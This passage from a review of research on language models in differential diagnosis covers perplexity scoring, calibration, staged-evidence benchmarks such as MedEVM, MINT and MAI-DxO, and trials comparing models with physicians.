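Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, its total probability is 0.04 and its perplexity is 5. If its full name has a third token that always follows the first two, the total probability is still 0.04, but the perplexity falls to 2.9. A longer name can therefore get a better score even though the disease is no more likely.

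The researchers calculated the perplexity of 11,698 diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 published case reports. Physicians had already marked each diagnosis as right or wrong. The median perplexity was 43 for right diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen right diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67 per cent of the time.

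Perplexity worked less well for ranking the diagnoses within a single patient's list. In about 90 per cent of the lists that contained the right diagnosis, its perplexity was lower than the average for the wrong ones, but a few very improbable diagnoses raise that average a great deal. The right diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only 24 to 25 per cent of these lists. That is better than picking at random from a list of ten, but GPT-4 had put the right diagnosis first in 63 per cent of them. Reordering GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have made them much worse, and Hirosawa and colleagues advise against using perplexity alone to rank diagnoses.

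It is also unclear how much the score depends on the patient's case. A familiar disease name is more predictable in any medical text, and published case reports often hint at the diagnosis. Counting the words shared by the diagnosis and the description separated right from wrong diagnoses 57 per cent of the time, so word overlap explains part of the result but probably not all of it. The researchers suggest scoring each diagnosis against another patient's description as a control. If "sarcoidosis" scored equally well there, its low perplexity would not be evidence that the case supports it. Some of the "wrong" diagnoses were also reasonable to consider, and a measure of support should not penalise them.

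### Good probabilities, wrong list

The distinction in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* between an overconfident model and one that answers despite low confidence is part of a broader framework. Applied to diagnosis, the framework separates three failures which can all look like premature closure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong confidence | The stated probability doesn't match how often the diagnosis is right | 95 per cent for a diagnosis that is right 56 per cent of the time |
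| Wrong decision | The model answers when it should ask, abstain or refer the patient | 56 per cent, but no question about past mania |
| Too narrow a spread | The model keeps returning to common diagnoses and leaves out other plausible ones | "Major depressive disorder" in every one of 100 answers |

The paper calls these semantic, metacognitive and distributional miscalibration. It proposes them for diagnosing failures and does not claim that they have separate causes. It says that one answer can show several of them. It reports no experiment on premature closure.

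In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how the probabilities a model states relate to its decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout brief descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition such as structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

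Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30 per cent probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one group. If heart disease is more common in that group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. The researchers found such information in every combination of model and task. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who had the condition by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match the true rates did not remove the effect.

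For the stronger models, a stated probability is a fairly good but imprecise guide to what the model will decide. When a model was asked for the same probability repeatedly, its answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. In most of the combinations, the models' decisions also shifted consistently towards diagnosing the condition as the stated probability rose.

A model still needs a rule for turning probabilities into a list. The simplest is to name every disease whose probability is above some cutoff. The woman from the clinic had a 56 per cent chance of bipolar disorder, and a positive interview with her sister would raise it to 92 per cent. The table shows which diseases a model with these probabilities would name.

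| Cutoff | Before the interview (56 and 44 per cent) | After the interview (92 and 8 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder |
| 20% | Both | Bipolar disorder |
| 5% | Both | Both |

The model names too few diseases before the interview if the cutoff is 50 per cent. Lowering the cutoff to 5 per cent keeps major depressive disorder on the list after the interview, which a benchmark that treated the interview as decisive would count as over-inclusion. But even 5 per cent would be too high a cutoff for aortic dissection. Better calibration would not correct either list, because the probabilities are equally good in every row.

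Cutoffs like these could explain the opposite errors on *MentalBench*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always named one disease and Gemma 3 27B nearly always named two. The models did well when they had to give a single best answer, which fits this explanation, but a model could also do well if the evidence raised its probability for the correct disease only from 50 per cent to 55. Asking for probabilities and lists in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did with probabilities and decisions, would help distinguish these possibilities. If Gemma gives the excluded disease 8 per cent in the resolved cases, its cutoff is too low. At 45 per cent, it has barely used the evidence, and no cutoff would reliably separate its resolved cases from its ambiguous ones.

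## What happens when evidence arrives step by step?

In most of the tests described so far, the model got the whole case at once. Rao and colleagues did stage their cases, but they asked their questions at fixed points and moved on regardless of the model's answers. A doctor learns one thing at a time and has to decide after each finding whether to name a disease or wait for more. A staged case can leave that decision to the model instead of the case's writer, so an evaluator can compare when the model commits with the evidence it had by then.

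Suppose a 58-year-old man has a painful knee, and his doctor is considering gout, pseudogout and septic arthritis. Gout is caused by urate crystals in the joint, and pseudogout by calcium crystals. Septic arthritis is a bacterial infection that can destroy a joint within days.

| Turn | New finding | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The knee became hot and swollen overnight | Gout, pseudogout, infection |
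| 2 | He had a similar attack in his big toe two years ago | Gout, pseudogout, infection |
| 3 | His blood contains a lot of uric acid | Gout, pseudogout, infection |
| 4 | Fluid from the knee contains urate crystals and no calcium crystals | Gout, infection |
| 5 | The fluid grows no bacteria | Gout |
| 6 | An X-ray shows swelling and nothing else | Gout |

Infection stays on the list at turn 4 because bacteria can invade a joint that already contains urate crystals. (Cultures do miss some infections, but the example treats this one as decisive.) The sufficiency boundary is the first turn at which only one candidate remains, which here is turn 5. If *C*(*t*) is the set of candidates still possible after finding *t*, and *y*\* is the right diagnosis, the boundary is

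$$t^* = \min\{t : C(t) = \{y^*\}\}$$

An ordinary accuracy score gives full marks for a correct diagnosis, regardless of when the model submits it. A model that correctly answers "gout" at turn 3 gets full marks, even though its submission is premature because the evidence still allows two other diseases. So does a model that waits at turn 5 and gives the correct answer at turn 6, which counts as a delayed submission.

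A doctor can close the list of diagnoses at the boundary, but treatment often has to start sooner. Many doctors would give this man antibiotics as soon as they had drawn the fluid.

### Wait or answer

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEVM, a benchmark built around this boundary. It has 1,050 cases from published case reports, covering 953 diagnoses. In each case, the model sees ten candidate diagnoses from the start and receives about 26 findings one at a time, in their original order. After each finding, the model either waits or names one candidate, which ends the case. A model that is still waiting after the last finding fails. The boundary comes at about the 21st finding on average, so a model has only four or five more turns to answer late.

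The table shows when nine models answered, as a percentage of all cases. The last two columns cover thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action. Accuracy is the share of submitted answers that were right, given first without thinking mode and then with it.

| Model | Early | At the boundary | Late | Never | Early, thinking on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
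| Qwen3 8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 10.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 99.7 | 30.5 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 99.6 | 55.4 → 17.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 94.9 | 70.2 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 |
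| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 | not tested | not tested |

No model answered exactly on time in even half of the cases. Qwen3 8B almost always answered too soon. The DeepSeek and Kimi models waited longer, but in about a third of cases they never answered. Some of these missing answers may be due to the set-up, because the prompt did not say how many findings there would be or which one was the last. A model could therefore fail by waiting for another test result that never came.

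Thinking mode raised the rate of early submission to between 94 and 99.7 per cent in all seven models that had it. Accuracy fell in six of them. Qwen3 14B scored 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing blindly among ten candidates. To score that low, the model must usually have answered after very few findings. Feng and colleagues do not establish why thinking mode has this effect. One possible reason is that companies train reasoning models largely on problems that contain everything needed for a solution, so long reasoning nearly always ends in an answer.

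A boundary can be off by a turn or two, so Feng and colleagues also counted any answer within two turns of it as timely. Qwen3 8B still answered early in 96 per cent of cases, and the models with thinking on did so in 86 to 98 per cent.

The rates for individual models are less reliable than the general pattern, so it would be unwise to use them to rank models by how long they wait before answering. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6 per cent of cases, up from 17.0 per cent, and gave no answer in 5.3 per cent, down from 30.9 per cent. The paper gives no clear reason for the change. Claude Opus 4.8, which appears only in the later comparison, answered early in 11.3 per cent of cases and gave no answer in 59.8 per cent.

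### Did the models know the answer?

A model may give a wrong answer early because it is overconfident, because it answers readily despite doubt, or because it lacks medical knowledge, in which case waiting would not help. To separate these explanations, Feng and colleagues read the model's token probabilities for the ten candidates after each finding. They did this in a copy of the conversation so that the measurement could not influence what the model did next.

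In cases that reached the boundary, the models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. This suggests they usually had enough medical knowledge to recognise the disease once they had the evidence. But an early answer ends a case, so these averages cover only cases in which the model did not answer before the boundary. Qwen3 8B had fewer than ten such cases.

A further check avoids this problem. The researchers took the cases each model had answered early and showed it the findings up to the boundary in a fresh conversation. Depending on the model, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49 to 78 per cent of the cases it had previously got wrong. The boundary finding alone raised the probability of the right diagnosis by 0.25 to 0.33 on average. So most models could have solved the majority of the cases they had answered early and got wrong. The remaining errors, between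 a fifth and a half, probably reflect gaps in knowledge or reasoning that waiting would not fix.

The researchers then reran the cases that models had answered too early. If a model tried to answer before the boundary, the program recorded a "wait" instead and delivered the next finding. From the boundary onwards, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B went from 10.4 to 55.6 per cent on 1,041 cases, and Kimi K2.5 from 45.8 to 79.5 per cent on 166. Because Kimi K2.5 seldom answered early, its gain over the whole benchmark was only 5.3 points.

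Any diagnostician does better with more evidence, so the direction of this result is no surprise. Its size is more informative, and so is how little the models lost. Only 1.9 to 6.2 per cent of the cases went from right to wrong or unanswered. The experiment does rely on a hint that no clinic can supply, since the program knew where the boundary was. (EVD-Harness, a system that Feng and colleagues built afterwards, has to judge for itself when the evidence is enough.)

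With thinking on, the Qwen models put their first choice ahead of their second by 99 percentage points or more on average, though most of their answers were wrong. This gap does not necessarily show overconfidence, because the researchers measured the probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. If the reasoning already concludes "gout", the next tokens will almost certainly repeat it, whatever doubts came earlier.

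### The same facts in another order

Once all the findings are known, the order in which a doctor learned them should not affect the diagnosis. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the boundary and left the rest in place, the final outcome changed in 29.0 to 52.9 per cent of comparisons.

Much of that follows from answering early, because a model that commits after five findings has seen a different five in each version. The fairer comparison covers only cases in which the model reached the boundary in both orders and so had the same facts. Its probabilities for the candidates were nearly identical in these cases, yet the outcome still differed in 6 to 21 per cent of comparisons for every model except Qwen3 8B, which had too few such cases to count. Some of this is general instability, since merely reassigning the letters A to J among the candidates changed 9.7 to 28.8 per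 cent of outcomes.

They also added misleading findings to 318 cases. In one, a man had been losing hearing in his right ear for a year, and the right diagnosis was a ball of fungus in the middle ear. The decisive finding came ninth, when a pathologist saw a tangle of fungal threads in material from the ear. The researchers inserted an ear-pressure test result that pointed to ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. For each case, they wrote a strong and a weak version of the misleading finding and compared the two.

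When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points more than the weak one. This is partly reasonable, because good evidence for fluid should make fluid more probable until something contradicts it. The mistake is to answer at that point. After all the original evidence had arrived, including the fungus, the models still gave the wrong disease 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points more probability in the strong version, which is harder to defend. Even when strong misleading findings came just after the boundary, they lowered by 3.9 to 17.9 points the share of cases in which the right diagnosis ranked first.

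### How firm is the boundary?

Language models built most of MedEVM. GPT-5.4 wrote the nine wrong diagnoses for each case, choosing ones that the complete evidence could exclude. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 then each marked the finding after which only the right diagnosis remained. Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three picked the same finding and a fourth model confirmed it. Of the 7,472 questions that entered this stage, 1,810 passed it and the other quality checks.

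Requiring the same answer from three models makes the boundary more reliable for the cases that remain, but it also makes those cases unusual. The models' answers will match most easily when one finding, such as a biopsy, settles the diagnosis. In many patients the evidence builds up gradually, and competent doctors would disagree by several turns about where the boundary falls. The researchers also removed cases that strong models could solve from superficial cues. An early guess is therefore more likely to be wrong in MedEVM than in ordinary practice, so withholding it has more benefit.

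Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 of the cases and judged 94 per cent of them accurate. The boundaries they marked themselves typically varied by less than a turn. These results are reassuring, but having practising specialists mark the boundary without the models' help would be a stronger test.

The strict definition also doesn't quite match the prompt. It counts an answer as premature unless the evidence excludes every other candidate, but the prompt told the model to answer once it could exclude them with "adequate confidence". A model that answered when it was 95 per cent confident arguably followed the prompt. This mismatch can't account for answers that were right 12 per cent of the time, but it may explain some near misses by the more careful models.

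For differential diagnosis, the biggest limitation is the list of ten candidates. The right disease is always on it, so the model never has to generate it, and a doctor who sees "middle-ear fungus ball" on a list has been given a large hint. As in the exam questions, the model also has no way to list the diseases still possible, so "wait" can mean that it has narrowed them down to two or that it hasn't narrowed them down at all.

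### An answer the model can take back

MedEVM treats a model's first answer as final, but *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets models revise their answers. Its benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 cases, mostly from exam questions, into pieces and reveals the pieces one at a time. In one version, the model gets the question and the options first, with an instruction to wait until it has enough information. In the other, it gets the question only after the last piece.

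The paper reports that more than 55 per cent of answers came within the first two turns, but models differed widely. These are the results for five of the 11 models on cases with nine turns.

| Model | Average turn of first answer | First answer right | Right with the whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 82.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 80.4% | 96.1% |
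| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.1 | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| Med42 70B | 1.0 | 40.7% | 90.7% |

Med42 70B, a model tuned for medicine, answered in 99.9 per cent of cases when given only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. It was right about 40 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. It may have memorised some of these public questions, or the options may have given the answer away, so an early right answer in MINT is weak evidence of good judgement.

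Models that could revise their answers recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5 per cent of the time and its last answers 94.8 per cent, almost the same as when the question came at the end. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0 per cent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. Fang and colleagues call this a latent capacity for self-correction, though it can be described more simply as the model using the rest of the case. The result does show that a capable model can revise a wrong early guess, as one would want with a working diagnosis. Small models were less dependable, and Qwen2.5 3B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

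Fang and colleagues recommend asking for the diagnosis only after all the information is in. A person consulting a chatbot can follow that advice, but it does not help a system that has to decide for itself when the information is complete, because the person who waits to ask has already made that decision.

The researchers also moved the laboratory results to different points in the case. When the results came at turn 2 of 10, GPT-5-mini immediately gave its first answer in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent when they came at turn 5 and 8.3 per cent at turn 10. The researchers describe laboratory results as a lure, like the uric acid level in the knee case. The effect is probably real but smaller than it looks, because GPT-5-mini usually answers by about turn 4, so few cases remain at turn 10 in which it could give a first answer. The percentages are also consistent with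 a sample of only 36 cases.

### Changing the decisive finding

Waiting for more evidence helps only if the model recognises the decisive finding when it arrives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedEinst* with complete cases, so answering too soon could not explain a failure. They made 5,383 pairs of simulated patients from DDXPlus. In each pair, the second patient matches the first, except that findings typical of a rival disease replace those that distinguished the first disease. In the knee case, this would mean replacing the urate crystals with calcium ones while keeping the sore toe and the uric acid.

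The researchers call the second patient a trap. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often the model, having diagnosed the first patient correctly, repeated that diagnosis for the second. The other two outcomes can be calculated from their published figures.

| Model | First patient right | Then: second patient right | Same diagnosis repeated | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
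| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |

None of these models diagnosed more than 30 per cent of the second patients correctly, even after a correct first diagnosis. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding altogether in more than a third of its errors.

The table gives little support for Chen and colleagues' argument that stronger models give the trap answer more often because they have learned the common patterns too well. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B solved the second case equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B had lower trap rates than GPT-5 only because they more often gave an answer that was neither correct nor the trap.

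The researchers' choice of cases also affects the figures. They kept only patients for whom the simulator gave the two leading diseases almost the same probability, within half a percentage point. The best answer for such a patient is "one of these two". A perfect diagnostician who had to name one would be right about half the time, so GPT-5's 54 per cent on the first patients doesn't indicate ignorance. The trap rate also counts only the pairs in which a model named the first disease. This selects cases where the model already favoured that disease, which probably raises the rate somewhat.

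The second patients are a fairer test, because their evidence should favour the rival diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96.1 per cent met all their criteria, including a logically consistent set of decisive findings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three models that vetted the pairs, yet both later got many of them wrong. Models can apparently confirm that a finding points to a named disease, but still overlook the finding when they have to make the diagnosis.

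### When the system chooses its own tests

All these benchmarks supply the next finding whatever the model does, whereas a doctor has to ask for it. The boundary between keeping several diagnoses and committing to one then depends on what the doctor asks for. For example, a doctor who drew fluid from the swollen knee straight away could skip the uric acid test.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tests step-by-step diagnosis on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each step it can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which it can't take back. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a result only in reply to a specific request. Another model, the Judge, scores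 the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and tests cost what a large US health system charges for them.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. Dr Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate them. Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr Checklist looks for errors. The panel gives a diagnosis only if its certainty passes a threshold. In the knee case, gout would lead the list after the uric acid result, but Dr Challenger would have to look for other explanations, which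 should lead the panel to test the joint fluid.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and misdiagnosed him. The panel, also running on o3, considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round and asked the man whether he had swallowed any sanitiser. He admitted it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

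| Diagnostician | Right diagnosis | Average cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | 7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | 2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | 4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | 7,184 |

These figures come from the preprint, in which MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the physicians. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, and according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The fourfold lead is therefore not the final result.

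The panel of roles affected o3's test orders far more than its diagnoses. When there was no budget, the panel cut the cost by 40 per cent, but the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and Nori and colleagues report an average improvement of 11 points. They suggest that weaker models consider too few diseases and so never order the tests that would reveal the right one. This is premature closure at an earlier stage than in MedEVM, where the right disease is always on the list.

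The study can't show directly whether the panel keeps the right number of diagnoses open. Dr Hypothesis lists three diseases whether the evidence supports one or six. The benchmark scores only the final diagnosis, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-supported answer. An answer that adds an unrelated disease to the correct one gets a 3 and counts as wrong. This makes sense when the published case has a single solution, but it gives no credit for justified doubt.

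The physicians were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they could not use search engines, reference sites or AI. In practice they would look things up and refer many of these patients to a specialist. They also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so this difference did not favour them. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

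When someone ordered a test that the real doctors had not done, the Gatekeeper, which simulates the patient, invented a plausible result. The researchers had first tried "not available", but that reply revealed which tests would not lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and makes its invented results consistent with it. Real tests produce false alarms and contradictory results, so a diagnostician in this simulation probably gets cleaner evidence than in a hospital and can commit sooner.

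The costs leave out the time a patient waits for a result and the danger of an invasive test. More importantly for deciding when to stop testing, none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false positives. If a system kept testing every tired patient until it found something rare, this benchmark would penalize it only for the cost of the tests.

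## How do models compare with physicians at drawing up the list?

In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms to seven language models and 22 experienced gastroenterologists, and asked for the possible diagnoses and the most likely one. The gastroenterologists named an average of 1.4 diagnoses per case, and the models named between 4.4 and 5.6. These counts point against Rao and colleagues' claim that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models collapse onto one answer. No clinician answered a question in the study by Rao and colleagues.

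The doctors may have had other diagnoses in mind that they didn't write down. The models' prompt asked for several diagnoses, and adding another takes a model almost no extra computation, while a specialist working through a long questionnaire has a good reason to stop at one. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that doctors would have done better than the models on Rao and colleagues' questions.

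The number of diagnoses listed also affects whether models or physicians appear to do better. The third column of the table counts lists that contained the right diagnosis or one close enough to be instructive.

| | Diagnoses named | Right or instructive diagnosis listed | Most likely diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 gastroenterologists | 1.4 | 29.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.2 | 53.4% | 24.6% |
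| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6 | 76.1% | 48.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and the doctors were equally good at picking the most likely diagnosis, so much of Gemini's lead in the third column probably comes from its longer lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the doctors on both measures, which longer lists alone can't explain. But it named about nine more diseases than the doctors did for every additional case it covered. A specialist stuck on a hard case might be willing to read nine more names, but in a clinic where most patients have ordinary stomach aches, they could lead to a lot of unnecessary tests.

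### Making the comparison fair

In a fair comparison, models and doctors get the same patients and the same facts. The doctors can take their usual time and look things up, which the doctors MAI-DxO outscored could not do. The lists have a maximum length or lose marks for bad suggestions, and the graders don't know who wrote which list.

Some of these conditions made a large difference in Yang and colleagues' study. The gastroenterologists' most likely diagnosis was right 37.8 per cent of the time when they used search engines, books or colleagues, and 18.7 per cent when they used nothing. The doctors chose whether to look things up, so part of that difference may come from effort. Claude's 48.9 per cent was still significantly higher than the doctors' score with help, but the gap was much smaller than without it.

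The comparison also depends on which doctors a study chooses. In 42 of the 67 cases, the patient's disease turned out to be outside gastroenterology. In the other 25, the best gastroenterologist picked the right diagnosis 64 per cent of the time and Claude 45 per cent, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Models have some knowledge of every specialty, which helps them most when a study gives specialists cases from other fields.

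### Doctors alone, with search and with a model

Google researchers ran an early comparison that met several of these conditions. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that they had trained further on medical text. They used 302 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, with the final diagnosis and the experts' discussion removed.

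Two internists from a group of 20 read each case. Both first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references, while the other used the model and could also search. The researchers asked the model for ten diagnoses. The table shows how often each kind of list contained the final diagnosis.

| Who wrote the list | In first place | Anywhere in the top ten | Average length |
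|---|---|---|---|
| Internists without help | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6.4 |
| Internists with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 6.9 |
| Internists with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% | 7.6 |
| The model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 requested |

The internists who used the model had the right diagnosis on more of their final lists than those who used search, but the two groups put it first about equally often. The model helped mainly by suggesting diseases the internists hadn't thought of. Its advantage over search was probably larger than it appears in the table, because the model group's unaided lists happened to be worse. About 29 per cent of them contained the right diagnosis, against 37 per cent in the search group. Both groups took about seven minutes to revise a list.

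The model beat the unaided internists even though only the internists could see the scans and tables of results. The model's longer lists don't fully explain its lead, since it also put the right disease first nearly twice as often. Specialists who had read the full case reports also judged the model's lists more appropriate than the internists'. But the specialists already knew the answer and may have found a list more appropriate because it included the right disease.

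### How hard published cases can flatter a model

Researchers like these case records because each has a confirmed answer and most doctors find them difficult. Later models do much better on them. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3 per cent of 143 such cases and put it first in 52 per cent.

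McDuff and colleagues warn against applying such results to everyday patients. They describe the cases as "puzzles", written with enough clues for a specialist to work out the answer, and say that nobody has such a complete and coherent account when a patient first walks in. The cases resemble the resolved cases in *MentalBench* in this respect, and models did well on those when they knew there was a single best answer.

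For differential diagnosis, the instruction to list ten diseases is a bigger problem than the difficulty of the cases. On *MentalBench*, some models nearly always named one disease and others nearly always named two. They would presumably name ten if a researcher asked for ten, so a test with that instruction can't detect that they are bad at judging how many diseases the evidence leaves open.

A system that always lists ten diseases could therefore do very well on published puzzles. But it might give the same ten for the woman from the clinic before and after the interview with her sister, which would help her doctor very little in choosing between two familiar disorders.

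Rare diseases also bias the comparison against doctors. A doctor who has never seen a certain parasite loses marks on a puzzle about it, but may be excellent at deciding whether a cough is asthma or heart failure. Published puzzles therefore can't show whether models are better or worse than doctors on ordinary patients. Models may well be better, since common diseases are easier to recognise.

### Real patients in an emergency department

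Brodeur and colleagues also tested models on 76 cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to the preprint, they drew the patients at random from two weeks of admissions to general medicine or intensive care, rather than selecting interesting cases.

OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two experienced internists each wrote a differential of up to five diagnoses at each of three stages, using text from the hospital's records. At triage, the text contained little more than the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. The second stage added the emergency doctor's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the third added the admission notes. Two other internists, who had settled each final diagnosis from the full record, graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the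 exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 9 more cases than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician was only two cases, perhaps partly because the later records contained the treating doctors' own assessments, which o1 and both physicians could read. Triage is therefore the better test of making a list from scratch. It is also the stage at which the evidence leaves the most diseases possible, so o1's larger lead there suggests that models don't simply fail when the diagnosis is uncertain.

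The blinding seems to have worked for most lists. Asked whether a person or a machine had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent. The first grader's guesses were nearly always right, so a few lists must have been recognisable. The graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists before they discussed their differences, which adds some noise to the results.

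This scoring doesn't penalise extra diagnoses either, so the study can't show whether o1 or the physicians dropped diseases as the evidence came in. The sample also leaves out everyone the hospital sent home, and many of those patients would have had harmless complaints that called for a short list or no tests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, says the study doesn't analyse which patients the model gets wrong.

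A separate experiment tested more directly whether models keep dangerous diseases on the list. Given only the triage information from 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92 per cent of the diagnoses that physicians had marked as ones a doctor must not miss. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, residents or attending physicians, though 18 cases could easily be too few to detect a real difference.

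Even with these limits, the emergency cases are the best evidence so far that a model can write a more useful first list than an experienced doctor reading the same notes. The model tested, o1, came out in December 2024, and current models would probably do better.

### Does seeing the model's list help?

Access to a model that outscored them barely improved physicians' performance in one trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and marked their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians who had GPT-4 apparently made little use of it.

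A 2026 trial called ALLIANCE also found no gain in accuracy, but for a different reason. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave three published cases of rare rheumatic disease to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. The physicians listed up to three diagnoses with probabilities, then revised them using either their usual resources or Prof. Valmed, a language model system with European approval for medical use.

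Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports how often physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right before and after they used either Prof. Valmed, an AI tool, or ordinary resources. The share of correct first choices rose from 22.2 to 33.3 per cent with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3 to 35.0 per cent with ordinary resources. The AI group took 94 seconds per case, and the other group took 206.

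On its own, Prof. Valmed also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 per cent of cases. Doctors who followed it closely could hardly have done much better, so the trial is better evidence about this system than about AI advice in general. The trial also had only three cases, so a single case where the system did unusually well or badly could change the overall result.

The results look somewhat better when all three of the physician's diagnoses are counted. The right diagnosis was among them in 49.2 per cent of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2 per cent without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it resembles McDuff and colleagues' result, in which the model added right diagnoses to the list but did not put them first more often than search did.

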